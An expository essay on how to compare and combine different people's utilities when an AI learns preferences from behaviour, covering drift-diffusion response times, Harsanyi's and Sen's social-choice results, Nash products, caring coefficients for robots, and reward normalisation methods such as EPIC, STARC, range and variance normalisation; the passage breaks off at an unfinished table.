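People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this to relax assumptions about noise. Without such assumptions, Ana's 88% doesn't prove that she prefers the short route on average. She might slightly favour it on most mornings and strongly favour the long one on the rest. But then she would choose the long route quickly.

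Their condition makes this precise. If an option wins a share p of the choices, the person prefers it (or is indifferent) as long as, for every time t,

share of the other option's choices made by time t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of this option's choices made by time t

For Ana, p/(1 − p) is about 7.3, so her long-route choices would have to be much faster than her short-route ones to break the condition.

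If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank differences in utility. If an option wins with probability p, the analyst uses the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choices of that option, rather than the average. On her days off, Ana chooses the coast over the museum 88% of the time and over staying at home 95% of the time. An analyst would compare the time within which she makes the fastest 14% of her choices of the coast over the museum with the time for the fastest 5% of her choices of the coast over home. If the first is longer, the coast beats the museum by less than it beats home, so the analyst can infer that she prefers the museum to home without asking her to choose between them.

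None of this gives a unit, because in this model the response time is an unknown decreasing function of the size of the difference in utility. If all the utilities and their noise were ten times as large, and a difference of 10 took as long to act on as a difference of 1 did before, every choice and response time would be the same.

A more specific model seems to do better. In the drift-diffusion model, which is common in psychology, evidence builds up at random until it reaches a boundary b in favour of one option or −b in favour of the other. On average it grows by v per second, where v is the difference in utility. A higher b means a more cautious person. With a standard amount of randomness,

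log-odds = 2bv

average time = (b/v) × (p − (1 − p))

The choices give the product of b and v, and the times give their ratio, so together they determine b and v. Suppose Ana takes 3 seconds on average to choose her route and Ben takes 1 second to choose his. Then v is about 0.50 and b is about 2.0 for Ana, while v is about 0.48 and b is about 1.0 for Ben. Choices alone, with both temperatures set to 1, gave Ana twice Ben's difference in utility. The times suggest that their differences in utility are almost equal and that Ben is simply hastier.

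*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model. It proves that choices and response times determine both the boundary and the scale of utility, and uses these data to estimate the average utility of a group of anonymous people, even if each person answers only one question.

That result assumes the standard amount of randomness in the evidence. If the amount is s, the log-odds are 2bv/s². Multiplying b, v and s all by ten changes neither the log-odds nor the average time. Response times therefore separate caution from strength of preference, but they measure both only relative to s. If Ben's evidence is twice as random as Ana's, his difference in utility is about 0.96, nearly twice hers. Time spent reading the question or reaching for the button also distorts the estimates unless the model allows for it.

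Echenique and colleagues set s to 1 and use the same boundary for everyone, which they describe as "tantamount to" assuming a common temperature. They name varying caution as a limitation and discuss adjustments for it.

The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Using response times as well as choices recovered the average trade-off between money and delay slightly better than using choices alone, with a similarity to the target of about 0.998 compared with 0.993–0.994, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence that response times help recover the direction of people's preferences, but not that they reveal the scale, because the similarity score ignores scale. The target was also an average of separate Bradley-Terry fits for each person, so it measured each person's preferences in units of their own noise.

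In other work on reward learning, *ResponseRank* uses response times only as evidence of which preferences are stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes both the randomness and the boundaries, which it sets at ½ and −½. The log-odds are then exactly v, as in a Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1, so the scale of reward is again a convention.

For one person, any of these units will do as long as the analyst uses it consistently. Each also has its own condition for meaning the same thing for two people:

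| Device | What it assumes about each person | When the unit means the same for two people |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature set to 1 | Nothing beyond the model of noisy choice | Both are equally noisy |
| Unit norm (Zhu and colleagues) | The reward isn't zero everywhere | Both have equally large rewards, by the chosen norm |
| Assumed length of the payoff weights (Virk and colleagues) | The length is known, if the temperature is to be more than a convention | The assumed lengths are right, in a unit that matters equally to both |
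| Weights that add up to 1 (*The Missing Coefficients*) | No weight is negative, and the weights aren't all zero | Both care equally in total about the listed qualities |
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 (Helzner) | The list of outcomes stays the same | The gap between worst and best matters equally to both |
| Calibration task (Ghosal and colleagues) | The temperature carries over from the task, and the person cares about its points | A point matters equally to both |
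| Money | Prices vary, and the model includes what else matters | A pound matters equally to both |
| Response times (Echenique and colleagues) | The drift-diffusion model holds, with randomness set to 1 | Both have equally random evidence, and a given difference in utility drives it equally fast |

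## Which rules for combining people's gains survive rescaling

A machine that serves both Ana and Ben may have no grounds for assuming that their utilities share a unit, but it can still look for a rule for combining their gains that doesn't require one. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has a test for such rules. If multiplying Ana's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of the facts, it shouldn't change how a rule ranks the plans.

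Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts developed the test between 1970 and 1980. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call it information invariance. One lists the changes to people's utilities that leave the facts as they were, and a rule passes if it ranks any two plans the same way before and after every change on the list. For utilities inferred from choices between gambles, the list contains every change of the form

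new utility of person i = aᵢ × old utility + bᵢ

where aᵢ is positive and each person can have a different a and b. Assumptions about comparability shorten the list. Under unit comparability, a must be the same for everyone, though b can still differ. Under level comparability, everyone's utilities must go through the same change, which can be any change that keeps larger numbers larger.

| Rule | What it favours | What it needs |
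|---|---|---|
| Sum | The largest total utility | Unit comparability |
| Maximin | The highest utility for whoever is worst off | Level comparability |
| Nash product | The largest product of people's gains | A reference point for each person |
| Pareto dominance | A plan that is better for someone and worse for nobody | Nothing |

Adding a different b to each person's utility doesn't change how the sum ranks plans, because every plan's total changes by the same amount. Maximin ranks plans by their smallest utility, so its ranking stays the same under any order-preserving change applied equally to everyone. In the Nash product, a gain is a person's utility minus their utility at the reference point. The subtraction removes b, and each person's a multiplies the product for every plan by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Pareto dominance compares each person's utilities only with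 their own, so each person's can be rescaled separately.

### Two plans for Ana and Ben

Suppose a robot can carry out plan A, which gives Ana a gain of 1 and Ben a gain of 5, or plan B, which gives Ana 3 and Ben 2. The table shows which plan scores higher under each rule, with A's score first. Maximin here scores each plan by its smallest gain.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ana's numbers × 4 | Ana's reference point lowered by 4 |
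|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A (6 to 5) | B (9 to 14) | A (10 to 9) |
| Maximin | B (1 to 2) | A (4 to 2) | A (5 to 2) |
| Nash product | B (5 to 6) | B (20 to 24) | A (25 to 14) |
| Pareto dominance | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Multiplying Ana's numbers by 4 changes which plan the sum and maximin each select. The sum switches to B, the plan Ana prefers, because her gains now look larger. Maximin switches to A because she no longer looks like the person who needs help. The sum's choice changes once the multiplier passes 1.5 and maximin's once it passes 2, so even a modest error in Ana's unit is enough to change the result.

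B has the larger product whatever the multiplier, because the comparison depends only on the ratio between each person's gains under A and B. Moving from A to B triples Ana's gain and cuts Ben's to 40% of what it was, which multiplies the product by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

In the last column, the robot has learned that Ana's fallback is 4 units worse on the original scale than it had thought, so her gains are 5 and 7. Moving to B now raises her gain by only 40%, and A has the higher product. Lowering her reference point by more than a third of a unit would be enough to cause this switch. This can look unfair, because Ana loses the plan she prefers when her fallback gets worse. Ranking the plans by sum gives the same result as before, because both totals go up by 4.

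Pareto dominance doesn't rank A and B in any column, because Ana and Ben disagree about which is better. It can only rule out a third plan if A or B is better for both of them.

### Why the product needs a reference point

Suppose a rule must rank three or more plans for any utilities people might have. It must follow unanimous preferences and compare any two plans using only the utilities those two plans give. Sen proved in 1970 that if each person's utilities can be rescaled with their own a and b, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which the ranking always follows one person's strict preferences.

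Plans A and B show why. Suitable values of a and b turn Ana's 1 and 3 into any other two numbers in the same order, and likewise Ben's 5 and 2. A rule that passes the test must therefore always favor the same person when Ana and Ben disagree, however little that person gains and however much the other loses.

Calling every disagreement a tie doesn't work either. Suppose plan C gives Ana 2 and Ben 1. Ana prefers C to A and Ben prefers A to C, so A would tie with C as well as with B. B and C should then tie too, but Ana and Ben both prefer B to C.

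The Nash product avoids the theorem by using the utilities of one more outcome, the reference point. Measuring each person's utilities from that point puts them on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that B triples Ana's gain. It is then hard to decide which outcome should count as zero.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes how Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura defined this rule for whole societies in 1979. Their reference point was one of the worst states imaginable for everyone, such as the death of every member of society. With a reference point that distant, the product ranks options much as a sum would if each person's gain were divided by their distance from that point. If death is 1,000 units below Ana's and Ben's present zeros, the product favours A. If it is 1,000 units below Ben's but only 100 below Ana's, the product favours B. A one-unit gain for Ana then counts about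 ten times as much as one for Ben, because death would be less bad for her on the robot's scale. Multiplying her numbers by ten still changes nothing, provided that the value of death is multiplied by ten too. The robot has to know how bad death would be for her compared with the gains at stake, and it can't learn that from choices between routes to work.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, use a nearer reference point to judge road tolls. Theirs is the cost at which a traveller would rather not travel, and a traveller's gain is how far the actual cost falls below it. If people's units aren't comparable, their conditions lead to a product in which each gain carries an exponent:

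(Ana's gain)^w₁ × (Ben's gain)^w₂

Rescaling doesn't affect the exponents, so a rule that gives everyone the same exponent has a definite meaning even when nobody knows the units. Equal exponents are still a choice, and others are possible. If Ben's exponent were 2 and Ana's were 1, the original numbers would give 25 for A and 12 for B.

If travellers do share a unit, Shilov and colleagues allow a family of rules that runs from the sum through the product to maximin as the planner cares more about inequality. Maximin normally needs level comparability, but it is allowed here because a common unit and a zero for each person make the sizes of their gains comparable. This version of maximin protects the person who has gained least, who may not be the person who is worst off. In a case study of Zurich, the same tolls could look much more or less efficient depending on which comparisons the planner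 allowed.

*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) also measures each person's gains in separate units. It considers people who both use electricity and sell it to the grid, where someone has to cut back when the grid can't take all their power. The paper assumes that nobody can say whether one seller values a unit of exports more than another does.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

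The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum in 1955 that doesn't begin with a common unit. It assumes that each person's choices between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the planner's choices do too. It also assumes that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

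planner's utility = w₁ × Ana's utility + w₂ × Ben's utility + a constant

The proof is easiest to follow when Ana's and Ben's utilities can vary independently:

1. If two gambles give Ana the same expected utility and Ben the same expected utility, neither of them minds which one the planner takes. The planner must then be indifferent too, so the planner's utility depends only on their two expected utilities.
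2. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages Ana's expected utilities, Ben's and the planner's. The same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant respects all these averages.
3. The weights can't be negative, because the planner would then object to helping one person at no cost to the other.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) use Lin Zhou's version for large populations in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, and explain that it can't guarantee everyone an equal weight unless the scale of each person's utility already means something. One commenter on the forum post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* wrote that "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum." A person's weight and the scale of their utility can't be determined separately, since doubling the scale and halving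 the weight leaves every total the same. When multiplying Ana's numbers by 4 switched the option with the higher sum from A to B, cutting her weight to a quarter would have restored the original totals of 6 and 5.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a theory's weight alone is a misleading guide to its influence. A firefighting robot can enter a room on the left or one on the right, and two moral theories score its options. The first theory counts expected lives saved and scores left at −1 and right at −2. The second is a theory of strict duties and scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The robot puts a weight of 99% on the first theory and 1% on the second. The weighted totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the theory with 1% of the weight determines the choice and the robot goes right. Dividing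 the second theory's scores by 100 would send the robot left.

Szabo and colleagues assume that both theories use the same scale, so the large numbers express how much is at stake under the second theory. A robot that has inferred Ana's and Ben's utilities from their choices can't assume that those utilities share a scale.

According to the forum post, the same problem arises with one person whose reward is uncertain. Suppose a robot knows that Ana prefers the coast to the museum and the museum to home. With home at 0 and the museum at 1, it assigns equal probability to the coast being worth 2 or 10. It can take her to the museum or take a gamble with a 20% chance of the coast and an 80% chance of staying at home. The museum scores 1 and the gamble averages 1.2, so the robot chooses the gamble. If it instead sets the coast at 1 and keeps home at 0, the museum is worth either 0.5 or 0.1. The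 museum then averages 0.3 and the gamble scores 0.2, so the robot chooses the museum. Averaging over possible rewards is a weighted sum, so it has the same ambiguity.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. The theorem's utilities describe choices between gambles and may not measure well-being.

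Ana's choices between gambles give the museum a utility of 0.3, with home at 0 and the coast at 1. Suppose her well-being at the museum is actually 0.09 and she dislikes risking her well-being. Her choices could then follow the square root of her well-being, which is 0.3 at the museum. If Ben is the same, a planner who satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions adds up square roots of well-being. Raising someone from 0 to 0.09 then adds as much to the total as raising someone from 0.49 to 1. This planner gives priority to people with little well-being, which utilitarians don't recommend. We can't tell from Ana's choices whether her well-being at the museum is 0.3 or 0.09.

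Harsanyi replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rule out enjoying or dreading a gamble for its own sake. On this view, if Ana will accept a large risk of staying at home to get a chance of the coast, it must be because the coast matters so much more to her than the museum, so her utilities do measure how much outcomes matter to her. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, defend expected utilities differently. They argue that, for preferences that meet these conditions, expected utilities and their normalised logarithms are essentially the only utilities that can share a unit in the paper's sense.

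Harsanyi's reply is plausible for the gaps between one person's outcomes, but it doesn't give two people's utilities a common unit. He answered that we can imagine ourselves in other people's positions. In an earlier argument from 1953, he imagined someone choosing a plan without knowing which member of society they would be. If they were equally likely to be Ana or Ben, they would maximise the average of the two utilities. But to take that average, they would already need to know how being Ana under plan A compares with being Ben under plan A.

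In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to a different assumption, that the planner's own choices follow expected utility. Suppose a robot can give an indivisible benefit to Ana or to Ben, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. With equal weights, the sum of their expected gains is 1 whether the robot gives the benefit to Ana or tosses a coin for it, although the coin seems fairer. The product of their expected gains is 0 if Ana gets the benefit for certain and 0.25 with the coin, so a planner who uses the product prefers the coin and violates the assumption. Someone who agrees with Diamond has a reason to reject Harsanyi's sum even when everyone's unit is known.

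### Choosing the weights openly

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue that planners should choose weights whose meaning doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, because choices can't reveal this. In their example, two groups of equal size have to choose between policies a and b. In the first group 90% of people prefer a, and in the second 70% prefer b. If a is 1 unit better than b for everyone who prefers it and 1 unit worse for everyone else, the average gain from choosing a over b is 0.8 in the first group and −0.4 in the second. These add up to 0.4, so a wins. If everyone in the second group felt three times as strongly, they would still make the same choices, but their average would be −1.2. The total would then be −0.4, so b would win.

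A planner can impose a scale. Relative utilitarianism, for instance, rescales each person's utilities to the same range and then adds them. But Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey object that a planner who imposes a scale can't claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense.

They propose combining choices instead. The planner gives each group a weight and picks a policy at random, using the weighted average of the groups' choice frequencies. With equal weights, the planner picks a with probability (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 60%. Tripling the second group's utilities changes none of its choices, so the probability stays at 60%. They prove that a planner must choose this way to respect every agreement among the groups about choice probabilities. For example, if every group is more than twice as likely to choose x as y, the planner must be at least twice as likely to choose x as y.

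The drawback is that the planner picks b 40% of the time even if everyone feels equally strongly and a is better on average. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend the rule by arguing that, as long as every group has a positive weight, it achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible total utility, however strongly people actually feel. A sum that uses the wrong scale can do arbitrarily badly.

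For price changes, the same approach supports looking at the median person's loss in money instead of the average loss. The planner sets the weights by deciding how many people of one type must become better off to match one person of another type, which requires no unit of utility. The result can differ greatly from the one reached by adding up money losses. When Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey studied the 1980s limits on Japanese car exports to the United States, they found that likely car buyers lost $319 on average, but that the median loss was zero to the nearest dollar. Exaggerated intensities do not distort the median, but it also ignores real ones, including heavy losses that fall on fewer than half the people.

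### Robots with caring coefficients

Some designers have built weights into a machine's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train a simulated robot to consider agents who will use the same place after it has finished. On its last step, the robot receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × sum over the other agents of [αᵢ × Vᵢ(final state)]

Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from the state the robot leaves behind. The designer chooses αᵢ, the "caring coefficient" for that agent.

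In one simulation, the robot's shortest route crosses another agent's garden. Every agent loses 1 for each step it takes, and the gardener loses 20 when someone walks through. If the robot gives the gardener's reward a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks round. With a coefficient of 10 it builds a fence, which loses it 50 and forces a third agent to take the longer route. The robot would also build the fence if the coefficient stayed at 1 and the gardener's reward were multiplied by ten. A robot that had inferred the gardener's reward from behaviour couldn't determine its scale, so it couldn't tell whether it was being considerate or excessive.

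A simulation in the 2021 preprint by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues illustrates how an error in scale can change a robot's decision. The robot and another agent both need the only key to a factory. If the robot leaves with the key, its return is −24 and the other agent's is −123. If it puts the key back, its return is −25 and the other agent's is −33. The robot gives up 1 and the other agent gains 90, so the robot puts the key back whenever its coefficient on the other agent's return is above 1/90, or about 0.011. A robot with a coefficient of 0.5 would still leave with the key if its estimate of the other agent's reward were a hundred times too small. The other agent's gain would then appear to be 0.9, which the robot would count as 0.45, less than the 1 it would give up.

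The designers also try rules other than the sum. In another simulation, six agents want to play with a doll, and the robot decides where to leave it. Maximising the average return puts the doll near most of the agents. Maximising the worst return puts it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If the robot is penalised for making agents worse off than they were at the start but not rewarded for making them better off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one agent. This last rule uses a reference point, but it still adds up losses across agents, so it needs a common unit. The simulation has one because every agent loses 1 unit of reward per step.

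The preprint includes a maximin version, which replaces the sum with the smallest value of αᵢVᵢ. In this version, a larger coefficient, which is meant to give an agent more priority, can give it less. If two agents' returns are −2 and −3, raising the first agent's coefficient from 1 to 10 gives −20 and −3, so the robot prioritizes the first agent. If the returns are 2 and 3, the same change gives 20 and 3, so the robot prioritizes the second agent. Adding a constant to every return can therefore make the robot neglect the agent that was meant to have the most priority.

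Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales. They suggest that the coefficients could correct for this but say the right values may be hard to find.

### Learning from several groups at once

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to choose one chatbot policy for several parties who disagree. They estimate a separate reward for each party from its comparisons of responses, then choose the policy that maximizes the average of the parties' expected rewards, the smallest of them, or their Nash product.

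They give an example showing why the parties need separate estimates. Half the people assign rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assign 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons, each response wins half the time, so a single reward model scores them equally. Averaging the two groups' rewards doesn't separate them either, since each response averages ½. With separate rewards, the product and maximin rules both select B, which gives everyone ½.

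The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale. It has no separate temperature for each party, so each party's reward is in units of its own noise. The zero point comes from a constant C₀ that Zhong and colleagues add to every party's reward to keep all the values positive. Comparisons can't determine C₀, and they acknowledge that changing it can change the best policy. Their guarantees hold only for the chosen C₀. They also describe giving the parties equal weight as a normative choice.

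The constant affects each rule differently. Adding the same number to everyone's gains raises the average and the minimum equally for every plan, so it doesn't change what those rules favour. The product for the original plans A and B becomes

plan A: (1 + C₀)(5 + C₀) = 5 + 6C₀ + C₀²

plan B: (3 + C₀)(2 + C₀) = 6 + 5C₀ + C₀²

Plan B has the larger product when C₀ is below 1, and plan A does when C₀ is above 1. The coefficients of C₀ in the products are the plans' sums, 6 for A and 5 for B. As C₀ grows, the difference between these sums outweighs the difference between the original products, so the Nash rule eventually ranks plans by their sums.

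A fixed constant also lets rescaling change how the product ranks plans. With C₀ = 2, plan A scores 21 and plan B scores 20. Multiplying Ana's gains by 4 before adding the constant changes the scores to 42 and 56, so the rule switches to B. The product's ranking survives rescaling only if the reference point's value is rescaled with the person's other utilities, as it is when the reference point is a real outcome, such as staying at home.

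## Normalising each person's reward before adding

A planner who wants to add up people's gains without knowing their units can first rescale each person's reward to a standard size. This only makes sense for a quantity that behaviour fully determines except for its unit, which rules out the reward for a single step and the value of a state.

### How shaping changes a measured loss

Shaping turned Ana's reward of −1 a block into rewards running from −11 to 8 in one case and from −1.54 to 0 in another, but she still loses 1.54 when her short route closes. If a planner divides that loss by the spread of the block rewards, the result is 0.08 when the spread is 19 and 1 when it is 1.54. When every block has the same reward, as in Ana's original reward, the spread is 0 and the planner can't divide by it.

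State values are no better as a basis for normalising, because shaping turns V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s) and so changes the gap in value between two states by the gap between their potentials. Suppose Ana finds her short street either open or blocked each morning. With a reward of −1 for every block she walks, a closure lowers the value of her front door from −1.9 to −3.44. If the front door on a blocked morning is given a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0, her first step on that morning has a reward of 9 and the value of the morning rises to 6.56. The closure now seems to make her 8.46 better off, although she walks the same routes as before on both kinds of morning.

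The considerate robots in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' work add up values of this kind. This works in simulations because the designers wrote the other agents' rewards. A robot that inferred the rewards from behaviour in one environment could mistake a harm for a benefit, even if it knew the unit of each person's reward.

Potential-based shaping does not change the difference in expected return between two policies that start from the same state, so only the unit of that difference is unknown. On a morning when both routes are open, Ana's short route has an expected return 1.54 higher than her long one, whatever the potential. A robot can use this gap as her loss when the short route is closed if it assumes that a long walk it imposes is as bad for her as one she chooses.

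### Removing shaping before dividing

Researchers who test reward-learning methods need to compare a learned reward with the true one, and the two can look very different while ranking every policy the same way. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, dealt with this by putting each reward into a standard form before comparing them. Their method, EPIC, replaces R(s, a, s′) with

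R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − a constant

The averages are over actions and next states that the analyst draws at random from fixed distributions, and the constant is γ times the overall average reward. To see that shaping has no effect on the result, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γm − Φ(s) to the average reward for leaving s, and γm − Φ(s′) to the average reward for leaving s′. In the formula, the Φ(s) and Φ(s′) terms cancel, and the change in the constant cancels the remaining terms in m.

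EPIC then computes the correlation between the two standard forms. The correlation subtracts each form's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to either form or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the result.

One drawback is that the random next states include impossible ones. EPIC may need Ana's reward for stepping from her front door straight to the far side of the city, and a reward learned from her walks is unreliable for such a step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate comparisons.

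*STARC* (2023) generalises the approach to a family of distances. The analyst puts each reward into a standard form, divides it by a norm, which is a measure of its overall size, and then measures how far apart the results are. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of zero. One suitable standard form uses the value function V of some fixed policy:

standard reward for a in s = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

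Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s′) by Φ(s′) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the Φ terms cancel. Averaging over next states also removes S′-redistribution, which EPIC does not remove.

If the fixed policy is for Ana to toss a coin at her front door to choose her route, the value there is −2.67. The standard reward is then 0.77 for setting off on the short route, −0.77 for setting off on the long one and 0 for every other block. All three versions of her block rewards give this same standard reward. Dividing it by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, changes 0.77 and −0.77 to 0.71 and −0.71.

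The division is harmless for checking whether two rewards recommend the same plans to one person, but more questionable as a way of weighing people. Like Zhu and colleagues' unit norm, it gives everyone who prefers the short route the same loss when this is the only decision, here 1.41. If Ana also chooses each evening between two options that matter more to her, with returns that differ by 10, the same division shrinks her loss on the street to about 0.22, even though her feelings about the street haven't changed.

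### Giving everyone a range of one

Economists usually normalise utilities over outcomes. For a robot, the outcomes can be policies from a common starting state, with expected return as the utility, so shaping no longer matters. Range normalisation sets

normalised utility of x = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

Adding these normalised utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. The main change was to let society's ranking of two outcomes depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other.

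The normalised numbers can be interpreted using gambles. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) measures the strength of a preference by how much probability would have to move from a person's worst outcome to their best to make up for getting the less preferred option. Based on her gambles, Ana values the museum at 0.3 and the park at 0.15, so her preference for the museum over the park has a strength of 0.15.

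To Harsanyi's conditions for a weighted sum, they add a condition of impartiality. Suppose two people disagree about two plans, their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and nobody else minds which plan goes ahead. Society must then be indifferent too. If Ana gains 0.15 and Ben loses 0.15, a weighted sum is indifferent only when

w₁ × 0.15 − w₂ × 0.15 = 0

so the weights must be equal. The same argument applies to any pair of people whose interests can vary independently.

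Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, get to the same rule by looking at the exchange rate that a planner's choices reveal between two people's chances of their best outcomes. They impose three conditions:

- The rate between Ana and Ben depends only on their own preferences. The planner can't give Ana extra weight because her tastes are unusual in her society.
- If everyone regards some outcome as equivalent to a gamble on the others, a change of mind about which gamble doesn't affect the rate. With a rich enough set of possible preferences, this stops the planner from giving people less weight for having bad taste.
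- The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

The rate must then be one to one. Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. They offer the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, and do not claim that a planner ought to satisfy them.

Karni and Weymark defend the rule on ethical grounds. They accept that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. If the gap between one person's best and worst outcomes is objectively larger than another's, the rule is meant to ignore the difference. On this view, range normalisation gives people an equal say, since nobody can move the total by more than 1, but it doesn't measure who has more at stake.

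### Giving everyone the same variance

An equal range may not amount to an equal say, because the range depends on only two outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising the variance instead:

normalised utility of x = [u(x) − average utility] / standard deviation of utility

Most of their article is about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, so theories take the place of people. In one example, Sophie could lie to a murderer to save her family. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories are given the same range, one lie is as bad under the second theory as going from the top of the scale to the bottom is under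 the first, so the 1% chance that lying is forbidden outweighs saving her family.

Suppose a robot has 100 possible plans. Ana cares only about whether her street is open, which it is in half of them, so she rates 50 plans at 0 and 50 at 1. Ben rates one plan at 0, one at 1, and the rest at 0.49 or 0.51 in equal numbers. When they disagree about two plans that Ben rates at 0.49 and 0.51, Ana's ratings differ by 1 and Ben's by 0.02, so range normalisation gives her preference 50 times the weight of his. Variance normalisation divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ana and 0.071 for Ben, and this reduces the ratio to about 7. But the gap between Ben's best and worst plans then counts about seven times as much as the gap between Ana's.

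Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support this with a geometric argument. They treat a person's list of utilities as a point in space, with one coordinate per outcome. If someone is indifferent between all the outcomes, their coordinates are equal and they have no influence on the decision. The further a person's point is from the nearest point with equal coordinates, the more influence they have. This straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so equal distances mean equal variances.

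But the same argument supports range normalisation if distance is the largest gap in any one coordinate, and equalising the average distance from the median if distance is the sum of the gaps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

Another of their arguments, drawn from voting theory, is that only variance normalisation makes every theory gain equally, in its own terms, from a tiny increase in its weight. If one counts only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, one should instead equalise the average difference between pairs of outcomes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on this work, is more pessimistic about it and says the search for a principled normalisation has failed "in a certain sense".

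These arguments do rule out some alternatives. The philosopher Sepielli once suggested equalising the gap between the best outcome and the average. If one person rates nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and another rates nine at 0 and one at 1, their utilities are mirror images, but the gap is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Equalising the gaps would therefore give the first person's preferences nine times the weight.

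### When the list of outcomes changes

Suppose Ana's possible outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Range normalisation divides by 10, so a loss of 5 counts as 0.5. If the planner adds an outcome at −90, the range becomes 100 and the same loss counts as 0.05. A robot choosing between this loss for Ana and a normalised loss of 0.3 for Ben would therefore switch from sparing Ana to sparing Ben, even if the new outcome is never chosen.

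Variance normalisation has the same problem, and it also requires choosing a weight for each outcome. With equal weights, Ana's loss of 5 falls from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.12 when the planner adds the outcome at −90. If that outcome has a weight of 1%, the loss falls to 0.49 standard deviations instead.

Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this kind of sensitivity. Dhillon and Mertens reply with a later passage from Arrow's own work. If we infer the strength of people's preferences from their rankings, Ana's and Ben's rankings of two outcomes aren't enough, because they show only which outcome each person prefers. We also have to look at how Ana and Ben rank those two against others, so the others can't be irrelevant. This is a good reply to the demand that no third outcome should ever matter, but it leaves open which other outcomes should matter.

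Dhillon and Mertens avoid such reversals by fixing one large set of outcomes in advance, including the best and worst that could happen to each person. An outcome at −90 would then have been on Ana's list from the beginning. But as with Kaneko and Nakamura's distant reference point, the planner must know how bad the worst outcome is for each person, and the people who dread it most get the least weight in everyday decisions.

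The opposite approach is to normalise afresh for each decision, using only the options available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this makes every decision equally important to everyone. With two options, range normalisation gives each person who isn't indifferent a range of 1, so it reduces to a majority vote. Ana and Ben's vote on which street to block is then a tie. Majority votes can also produce cycles. If three people rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any such method can produce cycles. They prefer to average over all the decisions someone might face, but admit that this is much harder in practice.

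*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev) takes a middle course by measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of plans and gambles where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If Ana and Ben are the only two people, Ana's worst outcome on the frontier is roughly what she gets when Ben gets everything he wants. Her range therefore measures how much she has at stake in their conflict.

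The table compares the methods on three plans. Plan X gives Ana 0 and Ben 10, plan Y gives them 5 and 7, and plan Z gives them 10 and 0. A fourth plan, W, gives Ana −90. W gives Ben 0 in the middle column, so nobody would want it, and 11 in the last column, so it is Ben's favourite.

| Method, followed by adding | X, Y and Z only | With W, which nobody wants | With W, which Ben likes best |
|---|---|---|---|
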